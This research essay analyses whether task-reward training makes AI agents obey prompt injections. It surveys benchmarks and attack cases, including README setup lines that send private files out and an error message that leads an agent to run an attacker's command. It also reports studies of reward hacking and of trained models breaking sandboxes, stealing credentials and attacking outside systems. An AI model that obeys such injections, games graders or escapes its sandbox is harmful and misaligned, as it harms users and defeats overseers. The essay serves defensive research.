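Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report a result in *AdvSim2Real* that seems to count against premise 4. They trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent in a simulated web, where a language model generates each new page. The first stage of training included no injections. The agent earned reward when a judge accepted that it had completed its task, and an algorithm much like GRPO compared its attempts. They then tested the agent against attackers that could add one instruction to a page, such as a notice that it must click a forbidden reset button.

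The agent completed 48.07% of tasks under attack before training, 54.74% after the first round and 54.34% after the third. Without attacks, completion rose from 74.89% to 79.33%. Attacks therefore lowered completion by 26.8 percentage points before training and by 25.0 points after the third round. On this measure, task rewards made the agent more capable but left it about as vulnerable to attack.

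Obedience may still have changed, because Hashmi and colleagues measured whether the agent finished the user's task, not whether it did what the attacker wanted. An agent that obeyed the notice and then repaired the damage would count as a success. They did not check whether tasks remained possible after an injection, and they say their comparisons do not establish that the first stage improves robustness. Still, their experiment is one of the few to combine ordinary completion rewards with injection tests, and they found no sign of the large deterioration that Wang and colleagues saw in their worst cases.

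### Reasoning training that weakens instruction-following

Some reward training makes models follow instructions less well. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports training models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, either by imitation of worked solutions or by GRPO with a reward for the correct answer. Both methods improved the models' mathematics but not their compliance with users' instructions, and the paper concludes that this kind of training weakens compliance. In summarizing such work, *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions evidence that long reasoning draws a model's attention away from the words of the instruction.

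This fits the analysis of the policy gradient. A reward for the right answer doesn't depend on whether the solution uses the language or length the user asked for, so training does nothing to maintain obedience to those requests. When the reward does cover instructions, obedience improves. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, includes a stage of reinforcement learning for instruction-following. Over the whole reinforcement learning pipeline, the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, rose from 88.33 to 95.4.

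These studies do not show that reasoning training protects against injection, because they measured only instructions from users. A model that follows all instructions less closely might ignore more of the attacker's, but it might also ignore the limits in the user's own request. The studies leave open which effect is larger. In the tests of Wang and colleagues, the user asked only for a summary, so following that request closely meant resisting the attack.

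### Comparisons between finished models

If reward training strongly increased agents' obedience to environment text, the most capable agents might be the easiest to hijack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in a public competition where 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. An attack normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user concealed this.

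Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak and could easily be chance (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3). Kimi K2 had nearly the same science score as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its general ability. Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, whose developers often rely on outcome rewards (2.51%, compared with 4.82% for agents using other tools). The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so effort was uneven across them.

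*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks with 56 different attacks. Attack success, as scored by a judge model, ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% and was again only weakly related to general ability. Newer or larger models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 obeyed 26.3% of attacks, compared with 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The lowest figure, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short.

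GPT-5's behaviour resembles what the argument about task rewards predicts. It often treated injected instructions as prerequisites of the user's task and carried them out along with the requested work, completing 94.3% of the tasks under attack. But an agent could learn that habit from earlier instruction training, from imitating examples or from task rewards, and observing it only after all three cannot show which was responsible.

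The measurements add uncertainty. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 19.6% of the time according to program-based checks, not 12.6%, which makes its improvement over GPT-5 look much smaller. Results also depend on the harness. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% succeeded again. Part of that drop is probably due to chance, because they selected attacks that had already worked once.

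Ranking finished models cannot isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because the models also differ in size, original training data, agent training and safety training, and developers rarely disclose these details. Laboratories also train models to resist injections, and the laboratories that invest most in agents have the strongest reason to do so. Suppose task rewards raised the success rate of injection attacks on a model by 20 points and later safety training lowered it by 25. The released model would look safer than one that had received neither, even though the rewards had made it more likely to obey injected instructions.

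## Malicious instructions that look like a step of the task

Comparing one model's responses to different injected instructions avoids part of this problem, because the model's size, data and training stay the same. If task rewards taught the model to obey, the effect should be strongest for instructions like those that helped it earn reward, such as setup commands and suggested fixes. Ordinary coding tasks don't reward it for sending the user's files to a stranger. The model should therefore be most vulnerable to malicious instructions that look like a step of the task.

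This prediction fits a habit of obeying whatever seems useful, since an agent that completely ignored where instructions came from would obey relevant and irrelevant ones alike. But the weakness could also have causes other than task rewards. Safety training that mostly covers blatant attacks would teach a model to resist those and leave it exposed to subtler ones. A good imitation of a setup step may also be hard to recognise.

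### Setup instructions planted in real READMEs

*You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReadSecBench, a benchmark built from the README files of 500 GitHub projects in five programming languages. One annotator added a malicious instruction to the setup or requirements section of each file, and two others judged whether it looked plausible there. Each instruction was meant to make an agent send a private file to the attacker. The paper counts an attack as successful only if the private data reached an external server, so it excludes cases where an agent complied but sent the wrong file.

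The main tests used a commercial computer-use agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Attacks succeeded up to 85% of the time. The success rate stayed high wherever the instruction appeared in the file, and even when it was only a small part of the text. Direct commands worked best. When the text only suggested an action, the agent tended to treat it as optional and skip it. Task rewards could encourage this, since optional steps rarely affect whether the agent finishes the task, but a sensible human reader might skip them too.

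The benchmark has no matching set of instructions that look out of place in a README, so the 85% figure alone does not test the prediction. A smaller experiment comes closer to testing it, because it varied how the file would leave the computer. The researchers put each instruction either in the README or in a document one to five links away, and made seven attempts at each distance.

| How the file leaves the computer | Successes with the instruction in the README | Successes at all six distances |
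|---|---|---|
| A copy command in the shell | 6 of 7 | 34 of 42 |
| An upload to an online service | 6 of 7 | 31 of 42 |
| An e-mail attachment | 1 of 7 | 8 of 42 |

The shell command succeeded about four times as often as the e-mail, a difference unlikely to be due to chance even with so few attempts. This matches the prediction, because setup instructions often include shell commands but rarely ask the reader to e-mail a file. But Kao and colleagues also found that the agent refused far more often when the instruction involved e-mail. They suggest that it had learned to treat communication with other people as riskier than commands and file operations. If so, the gap comes from uneven safety training.

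In the same experiment, the agent followed instructions to remove traces of the theft with a shell command in 37 of 42 attempts. This result fits the prediction less well, because removing traces does nothing to install software. The agent seems to have responded more to the form of the instruction, a command in a setup guide, than to whether the command was useful.

Kao and colleagues also tested four models in a simulation that offered them functions for leaking data, and the models called one of these functions in 46% to 79% of runs. These are older models, and the simulation measured only whether they tried to comply. Attacks on newer models succeeded far less often in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, although the attacks and scenarios differed. The ReadSecBench figures are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of instruction than for estimating the risk from current agents.

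### Attacks that stay close to the user's request

A direct test of the prediction needs both relevant and irrelevant attacks on the same tasks. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *On Task, Off Track*, using a benchmark called NTBench. In their example, a user asks for a public workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start. One attacker adds an instruction to abandon the announcement and print an irrelevant word. Another adds an instruction to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. The researchers call the second attack near-target because the result still looks like a legitimate answer.

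Formally, they start from a correct outcome *y*_ref and define the near-target outcomes as

{*y* : *d*(*y*, *y*_ref) ≤ ε} ∩ *D*

Here *d* measures how much two outcomes differ in content and structure, ε is the largest difference allowed, and *D* is the set of incorrect or harmful outcomes. A harmless paraphrase of the announcement is close to the correct answer but not in *D*. A language model wrote the target outcomes and the instructions meant to produce them. The researchers used automated checks and human reviewers to confirm that the targets were incorrect or harmful.

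The researchers tested seven models on language tasks, such as answering questions and summarising documents, and on agent tasks from two existing benchmarks. Each model faced three attacks per task, and the researchers recorded the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded. For every model, in both settings, near-target attacks succeeded on more tasks than attacks with a fixed, unrelated aim. On the language tasks, the difference was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer and 1.7 to 17.3 points when the attacker wanted a harmful one.

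The gap was large even for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The fixed attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks, compared with 36.7% for attacks meant to produce an incorrect answer and 18.4% for those meant to produce a harmful one. If the three attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, 3.2% and 36.7% would correspond to about 1% and 14% per attempt.

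These results confirm the predicted pattern, but they are weak evidence that task rewards caused it. The gap also appears in summarising and question answering, where the model has no software to install or failed commands to repair. The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B suggests that defensive training can contribute to the gap. A model could learn to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's request while still accepting changes that seem relevant to it. This possibility led Gong and colleagues to build the benchmark. Tailoring may also explain part of the gap, because the model that wrote the near-target attacks saw the user's request and an accepted answer for each task.

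*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) examines which of the user's requirements an injected instruction can override. It tests 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions, some of which simulate agents for coding, retail or health support. On average, models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, but followed the user's request in only 69.6% of conflicts with tool output. The two groups of scenarios test partly different requirements, so the difference does not come only from the source of the instruction.

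In the conflicts with tool output, models were better at protecting private information and refusing unauthorised tool actions than at preserving the content and format of their answers or completing the user's task. The attacks on task completion try to redirect the agent, make it refuse or make it leave out a required step. An agent that obeyed them in training would often leave the task unfinished and lose its reward, so task rewards should have taught models to ignore them. Running an extra command, by contrast, resembles the steps that coding agents earn reward for. Task rewards alone would therefore have produced different weaknesses. A focus on leaks and dangerous actions in safety training would better explain the results, although attacks in some categories may also be better written than those in others.

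### A failed setup and a harmful repair

Error messages are a natural place to hide an attack, because a coding agent has to respond to errors to make progress. In June 2026, two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, published a demonstration called *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026). In it, a developer asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installs the required packages and tries to use the project, which stops with an error message naming a setup command. The agent runs that command, which starts a script. The script fetches another command from a record the attacker controls and runs it, giving the attacker control of the developer's account.

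No file in the project contains the harmful command itself, so someone reviewing the files would see only a script that retrieves a configuration value. The command was also never visible to Claude Code, which encountered only an ordinary error with a routine fix.

The demonstration is hard to place in the argument about obedience, because the obedience and evidence rules would both lead an agent to run the setup command. Even the authorisation rule would probably allow it, since someone who asks an agent to set up a project has implicitly asked it to run the setup command. The agent's mistake was to run the command without finding out what it would do. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything those scripts download.

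Task rewards could still contribute to this kind of mistake. In a disposable training container, an agent that inspects the script first uses more turns and earns the same reward as one that runs it immediately. If turns are limited, the cautious agent might even succeed less often. Training could then make agents less careful about what they run without making them more willing to follow a stranger's unrelated requests. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated the attack on one agent and gave no success rate, so their work shows that the weakness exists but not what caused it.

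### Odd instructions that reveal unreviewed code

*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two Linux projects that have used agents' obedience for a harmless purpose. Their maintainers receive AI-generated code that contributors never checked, so they added instructions to AGENTS.md that leave a visible mark when an agent follows them. NetworkManager, which manages network connections on Linux, requires any bot that writes a commit message or other communication to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief), and the project's automated checks search for it.

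The other project, systemd, starts and manages services on most major Linux distributions. Under its *AGENTS.md*, an agent that changes any source code must add a note at the top of the README. A person must delete the note to confirm that they have reviewed the contribution, so if it is still there when the code arrives, probably nobody has reviewed it. Whittaker (2026) reports in *systemd 262 Released with Static PID 1, Intel TDX, TPM Improvements* that the version released on 22 September 2026 includes this safeguard. This is an unusual use of the file, because under an earlier version, maintainers should add instructions only for things they have seen an AI agent get wrong.

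Neither instruction helps an agent write working code. An agent that ignored "biblioklept" would pass the same tests as one that included it, so a reward based on those tests does not, on average, push agents towards obeying. If agents reliably follow such instructions, a habit of obeying only what helps them finish cannot explain this. Either they have a broader habit of obeying instructions, or earlier training taught them to follow context files.

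Following these instructions is also not necessarily a mistake. A user who asks an agent to prepare a contribution can reasonably expect it to follow the project's rules for contributors, and systemd's note encourages the user to review the code. Churchill argues that the traps work because agents reliably obey the file, but gives no figures for how many contributions the traps have caught. The traps can help a maintainer even if only some agents reveal themselves.

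### Whether anyone could recognise the imitation

If nobody can tell malicious setup steps from real ones, training may have little to do with why agents follow them. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people from a European university, all of whom had used README files before, to review three of the altered files each. None of them identified a planted instruction as suspicious. In 53.3% of the 45 reviews, the participant noted nothing abnormal, and in another 40% they flagged only grammar or awkward wording. In the remaining few, they expressed only a vague unease.

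The researchers had asked the participants to improve the files' clarity and deliberately did not mention security, to find out what people notice in ordinary reading. The study shows that people overlook these instructions when they are not looking for them. Someone about to run a command that copies a private file to an unknown server might be more careful. The detection tests are better evidence that the instructions are hard to recognise, because detectors are used specifically to find them. Kao and colleagues tried 12 rule-based scanners and 6 language models, and none detected the attacks reliably without also flagging too many harmless files.

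People who supervise agents may not be much more careful than the agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses research that traced such installations to agents including Claude and Codex. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that agents accept vendors' documentation as true and that their supervisors don't question it either.

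To distinguish this explanation from an effect of training, researchers would need to measure the gap before and after training. They could write pairs of instructions, one resembling a setup step and one plainly irrelevant, and record how often a model obeys each. They would then train one copy of the model on tasks where following a project's instructions helps, and another on the same tasks with the software already installed, so that following the instructions makes no difference, and repeat the measurement on both. If the imitations are just hard to recognise, the gap should exist before training and change about equally in both copies. If rewards for following useful instructions are responsible, the gap should widen more in the first copy. Wang and colleagues measured obedience before and after training, but most of the actions they injected had nothing to do with the user's request,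 so their experiment cannot show whether this gap changed.

Such a study should compare log-odds as well as percentages. Suppose training doubles the odds of obeying every instruction. Obedience to the imitation setup steps might rise from 20% to 33%, and obedience to the irrelevant instructions from 2% to 4%. The gap between them would grow from 18 to 29 percentage points, even though training had affected both kinds equally. On the log-odds scale, the gap would not change.

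Harmless instructions like NetworkManager's would make good test items, because safety training is less likely to affect how a model responds to them. The researchers could also ask each copy of the model to identify the planted instructions. If a copy recognised them as well as before training but obeyed them more often, difficulty recognising them would not explain the increase.

An agent that correctly judged every instruction it read could still run an attacker's code. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack in which Claude Code unpacks a downloaded archive and then runs code that loads a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard component. The attack exploits the way the software finds its components.

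## Changing the tasks so that blind obedience earns no reward

Developers write the training tasks, so they can change when obedience is rewarded. Training pushes an agent towards following instructions in a file only if the rollouts that follow them succeed more often. A developer can design tasks so that following the instructions gives no advantage, helps only when the user has permitted it, makes success less likely in some of the tasks, or wastes effort when it isn't needed. None of these approaches requires a grader that can recognise an attack.

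### Putting the task in the user's message

The simplest approach is to give the agent its whole task in the user's message, so that it never has to obey a file to learn what to do. Several training systems already work this way. *ClawGym II* (2026) defines a task as a pair (*u*, *W*₀), where *u* is the user's instruction and *W*₀ is the workspace of files and services in which the agent starts. *LEGO-RL* (2026) separates the problem statement from the repository. *Rufus-Air* stores the wording of each task in a file called instruction.md, but the agent may still receive that text as its prompt. Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* explains that Harbor, a task format with the same layout, uses the text of instruction.md as the agent's prompt and keeps the file outside the environment folder.

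Some environments do the opposite and reward the agent for following instructions it finds. According to *TALES* (2025), the game generator TextWorld was originally a framework for training agents by reinforcement learning. In its cooking games, the agent must find a recipe and follow it to prepare the ingredients. *TALES* awards a point for each sub-goal, so a score can credit individual directions as well as the finished meal. In the version used in *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026), which trained a routing component rather than the agent, the prompt tells the model to read the cookbook and process the ingredients "as the directions say". The generator creates a recipe for each game, so an agent that ignores the cookbook will almost never win. In the notation of premise 2, *s*₀ is close to zero, and the incentive to obey is about as strong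 as it can be.

Prompts for office and computer work can have the same structure. In an evaluation described in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the main prompt names a file and says that the goal described there is the agent's current task. Wang and colleagues trained agents on similar requests. In both cases the user has authorised the file, so the agent is right to obey it. The problem is that every success then comes from doing what a file says.

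Moving the goal into the user's message does not change the README example, because the user already states the goal there and the agent still needs the setup script. A developer could go further by installing the database in advance or copying the setup steps into the request. Obeying the README would then not make the agent more successful, but the agent would get no practice at using documentation, which it needs in real projects. The separation between the user's instructions and tool outputs also disappears if the training software delivers tool outputs as user messages, as in Gandhi and colleagues' loop.

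This layout is a proposed defence against injection that has not been directly tested. One test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the goal in the user's message and one with the goal in a file, and compare their attack success rates.

### Stating the permission, and the idea of inoculation

When a task does depend on a file, the developer can add permission to the prompt, such as "Follow the setup steps in this repository." The developer hopes the agent will learn to obey the file only when the user has given permission.

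This resembles inoculation prompting, which researchers have tested mainly on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. The developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt, then removes it after training. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) train a model on answers that are always in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model still writes in capitals but answers in English.

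Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, to imitate solutions that pass the one visible test by returning its expected answer and fail on other inputs. The inoculated version was trained on the same solutions, but each prompt asked for code that works only on the provided test. When the researchers removed this request, the inoculated model hacked less and wrote more correct solutions than the model trained without it. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so changing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the result.

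Wichers and colleagues think the method works because a model that already hacks when asked doesn't have to learn the behaviour more generally. The mathematics of a yes-or-no choice fits this explanation. If *p* is the model's probability of making the choice, the gradient on its log-odds is 1 − *p* when supervised training imitates that choice. With task rewards it is *p*(1 − *p*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀), where *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the scores for making and not making the choice. Both gradients approach zero if the prompt alone raises *p* close to 1. Prompts that elicited more of the behaviour before training should therefore inoculate better, and the researchers found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across their four settings. However, some prompts worked on the Qwen 2 model even though none had made it hack before training.

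The method is sensitive to wording. In a task designed to make a model agree with users' answers, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Complex traits may need very detailed prompts. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, the only prompt that worked borrowed heavily from the prompt that generated the training data. Permission to follow setup steps is easier to describe, so this may be less of a problem for READMEs.

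### What happened in reinforcement learning

Wichers and colleagues used only supervised training, but Jose and Stastny (2026) tested inoculation with GRPO in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems that had incorrect test cases and came with hints about ways to cheat. Models that learned to hack also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. When the researchers added a prompt that made hacking acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to. Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

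That experiment measured whether the hacking led to other misbehaviour. For READMEs, it matters more whether the behaviour itself stops when the permission is removed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every attempt when the prompt pointed to it during training, and almost never once the researchers removed that text.

Prohibiting a behaviour while rewarding it can backfire. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment in which strict warnings against hacking increased misalignment, while permission to hack greatly reduced it. A developer could make a similar mistake by telling an agent to ignore every instruction in a file and then rewarding it for tasks that require those instructions, which would teach the agent that breaking a stated rule earns reward.

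*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Nobody appears to have tested inoculation prompting on instructions in environment text, and the aim there would be different. Developers never want a released model to hack, but after inoculation a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the training prompt. Africa and Holmes address this by replacing the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type. In one experiment with dangerous sports advice, typing the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a recent variant of inoculation that keeps an English prompt, and 0.1% of the time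 after training with their token. For instructions in a README, the user's permission should bring the obedience back, but nothing else should.

### Why permission needs contrast

Inoculated behaviour often returns under prompts other than the one used in training. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could trigger the misbehaviour. The models had associated it with something broader than the request used in training.

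Anthropic saw a habit spread from some prompts to others in a similar way during ordinary reinforcement learning. Some of its training prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says it rolled back three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing this and other signs of reward hacking.

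Wang and colleagues' agents show the same problem with instructions in files. Every request during learning stated the permission, and attack success still rose. This doesn't contradict the inoculation results, because inoculation studies compare training with the request to training without it, whereas Wang and colleagues compared agents before and after learning. They did not train agents on praise for obeying files without stated permission, so stating the permission may have limited the rise.

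If the permission appears in every training example, an agent does not have to learn to behave differently when it is missing. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested a remedy in six supervised training setups. In one, most examples combined useful historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports, while a clean 5% gave only the background. Standard inoculation puts a request for the unwanted behaviour before every example, including the clean ones. Dymkiewicz and colleagues instead gave the clean examples varied prompts that did not request it, and repeated those examples until they filled 25% of the training positions.

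The unwanted behaviour then appeared less often under ordinary prompts in all six setups, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples equally often, but with the request in front of all of them, produced a smaller improvement, so repetition alone does not explain the result. Putting bad answers under the ordinary prompts substantially increased the unwanted behaviour, while needlessly inoculating good answers had little effect.

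For READMEs, the equivalent is to mix tasks that give permission to follow the instructions with tasks that contain similar instructions without that permission. In supervised training, the examples can show the agent leaving alone the instructions that lack permission. With task rewards, the mix isn't enough by itself, because if the user asks for a summary and the grader checks only the summary, an agent that also runs the setup script earns full reward. In Wang and colleagues' controls, the contrast that worked came with explicit praise for leaving the task undone.

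### Mixing in wrong and outdated instructions

A task's own checks can provide some of the contrast between instructions worth following and those that aren't. If a README gives a command that no longer works, an agent that runs it and trusts the result will often fail those checks. Bhoopchand and colleagues had the same idea when they suggested, but did not test, training their bot-following agent with experts of varying quality.

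Suppose the README is correct in 80% of the training tasks. In the other 20%, its setup command is obsolete, but a configuration file elsewhere in the project contains one that works. One agent always follows the README. Another first checks the README against the configuration file and uses whichever command is right. The results below use illustrative success rates for the two agents.

| Training tasks | Share of tasks | Always follows the README | Checks first |
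|---|---|---|---|
| Correct README | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Obsolete README | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| All tasks | 100% | 66% | 80% |

Checking raises the success rate by 14 percentage points when 20% of READMEs are wrong. For an agent that checks half the time, the push towards checking is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.035. If only 1% of READMEs are wrong, the gain shrinks to 0.7 points. The gain also depends on the project containing the working command. If the agent had to guess, and succeeded only 30% of the time when the README was obsolete, checking would gain only 4 points, still with 20% of READMEs wrong.

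Training on such a mixture is a proposal, but Kuang and colleagues' READMEs with inserted errors, which they built for evaluation, could serve as training tasks. The errors must affect whether an agent passes the tests, because most of the agents that followed outdated files in Xu and Wu's study still passed.

*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of 65 office tasks, offers a model for tasks with contradictory instructions. Each task has a handbook that determines how to do the work. In one, a university staff member wants help scheduling exit interviews, and the agent has to reconcile the handbook's rules with later e-mailed amendments, which the prompt has declared authoritative, and with ticket comments and free calendar slots. In several other tasks, an agent that carried out the latest instruction it read would fail, because the correct outcome is to put the request on hold and notify the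 right person.

These contradictions come closer to teaching authorisation than obsolete commands do, because the agent must work out whose text has authority. An agent that learns from obsolete commands to distrust those that break the build has learned only the evidence rule, which won't stop an attacker's command that leaves the build intact. If a malicious line uploads a private file and then creates the database as expected, the test passes and the agent earns its reward.

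### When a faulty task teaches something worse

A developer who adds wrong instructions carelessly can produce a task that no honest agent can finish. Matter's repositories were deliberately built this way, so a reward for passing their tests would go only to agents that faked a missing package.

Anthropic published evidence about such tasks on 31 August 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The company says that training environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, are "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and reinstated them only after repairs. Anthropic suspects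 that defects it missed contributed to the incidents, but does not consider cheating in training their only cause.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of these defects by training a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model seemed well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so ordinary safety evaluations might not have revealed the change.

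The experiment used only hackable environments, so it does not show how much harm a smaller share would cause. It also did not measure obedience to injected instructions. Still, a model that will do almost anything to satisfy a grader would be easy to manipulate with an injected instruction presented as a way to pass a test.

A developer who adds wrong instructions should therefore confirm, for every task, that an honest agent can finish it and that following the wrong instruction makes the agent fail. Anthropic already asks outside organisations that test its models to confirm the first of these for their own evaluations.

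### Making irrelevant instructions cost effort

A README might also ask the agent to print a list of the project's contributors. The test passes whether or not the agent complies, so on average, training on this task neither strengthens nor weakens the agent's tendency to obey. An agent that begins training with a habit of obeying will keep it, apart from chance drift and the effects of other tasks.

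A small cost for every step the agent takes would change this. Let the cost be *c* per step, and suppose that obeying the irrelevant instruction takes *k* steps. The push on obeying is then

−*p*(1 − *p*)*ck*

If an agent obeys 60% of the time, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and an irrelevant instruction takes three steps, the push towards obeying it is −0.0072. The push towards running the useful setup script was +0.12. If the agent had only one general habit of obeying, it would take about 17 irrelevant instructions to offset one useful script. The design works better if the agent can already tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, because training can then weaken its habit of obeying the irrelevant ones without also weakening its habit of obeying the relevant ones.

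Standard GRPO can magnify a small penalty because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose eight rollouts all succeed and differ only in that four of them obeyed the irrelevant instruction. Those four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1, however small the penalty is. Real rollouts also vary in length for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of ten steps, the gap in advantage between obeying and ignoring the instruction falls from 2 to about 0.3. When about half the rollouts fail, most of the variation in reward comes from success or failure, and the gap is only about 0.06. The penalty therefore has the most effect on tasks the agent always solves, which would otherwise provide no training signal.

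The penalty per step also has to suit the length of the task. *Rufus-Air* trains on coding episodes of tens to hundreds of tool calls, with a reward of 1 or 0 and no adjustment for individual steps. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, a successful run of 150 calls would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is worse than giving up at once.

This design has not been tested directly either, and it could discourage behaviour that developers want. An agent that takes an extra step to read a setup script before running it, or to follow the project's rules for commit messages, would earn less reward than a less careful agent that passed the same tests. Attackers can also keep their instructions short. Uploading a user's passwords may take a single command, so a penalty of 0.01 per step would reduce the reward for finishing the task by one hundredth.

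## Penalising agents for carrying out injected instructions

Developers can plant injections in the training tasks and subtract reward when the agent carries one out, rather than for every step it takes. They know which action each injection is meant to cause, so a program can check at the end of the run whether the agent took it, for example by looking for the user's file on an outside server.

### How large the penalty must be

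Suppose the agent earns 1 for completing the user's task. If it obeys an injection, the checker detects this with probability *d*, and the agent then loses *c*. A share *q* of the training tasks contains a helpful instruction, and obeying it raises the chance of success by *D*. The other tasks contain an injection that has no effect on the user's task.

An agent that cannot tell the two kinds of text apart has a single probability *p* of obeying. Averaged over all tasks, obeying gains *qD* and costs (1 − *q*)*dc*, so the push on the log-odds of obeying is

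*p*(1 − *p*)[*qD* − (1 − *q*)*dc*]

Training discourages obedience only if this is negative, which requires

*c* > *qD* / ((1 − *q*)*d*)

The table gives this threshold when obeying a helpful instruction raises success by 30 points (*D* = 0.3).

| Share of tasks with a helpful instruction | Threshold if the checker catches every obeyed injection | Threshold if it catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.7 | 11.4 |
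| 80% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When 95% of tasks contain helpful instructions, the penalty for obeying an injection must exceed the reward for five completed tasks before training discourages obedience overall. With a penalty of 1, the agent would still learn to obey instructions, including injected ones. A penalty of 6 would prevent this, but the agent would also learn to ignore helpful instructions, and its success rate on the tasks that contain them would fall by up to 30 percentage points.

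An agent that can tell helpful instructions from injections has a separate probability of obeying each. The penalty affects only its response to injections, so any positive *c* discourages obeying them without discouraging the use of helpful instructions. The exception is an injection that also helps with the task. If a malicious line uploads a private file and then creates the database that the test needs, raising the chance of success by *e*, the penalty must exceed *e*/*d*, where *d* is the chance that the checker catches the upload. With *e* = 0.3 and a checker that catches half the uploads, the penalty must exceed 0.6.

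Real models probably fall between these cases. Suppose an agent recognises nine out of ten injections and mistakes the tenth for an ordinary setup step. If 5% of tasks contain injections, only 0.5% contain one that the agent confuses with helpful text. For those, the threshold penalty rises from 5.7 to 57. A modest penalty would therefore stop the agent from obeying obvious injections but not convincing ones. Increasing the number of convincing injections in the training tasks would help more than raising the penalty.

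Standard GRPO's division by the standard deviation also limits the effect of a larger penalty. Once the penalty accounts for most of the variation in a group, doubling it also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. For example, suppose an agent obeys embedded instructions half the time, in helpful and injected tasks alike, and its success rate on helpful tasks is 80% when it obeys and 50% when it doesn't. Each helpful task pushes it towards obeying by about 0.16, and each injected task pushes it the other way by at most 0.5, however large the penalty. At least 24% of the tasks would have to contain injections before training discouraged obedience, so no penalty would be large enough if only 5% did.

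### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues built the IH-Challenge training set to teach models OpenAI's instruction hierarchy. A model that obeys an attack in this training loses the whole reward. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three problems the data set has to avoid: a model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, a judge model may grade wrongly, and the model being trained may learn a shortcut such as refusing everything.

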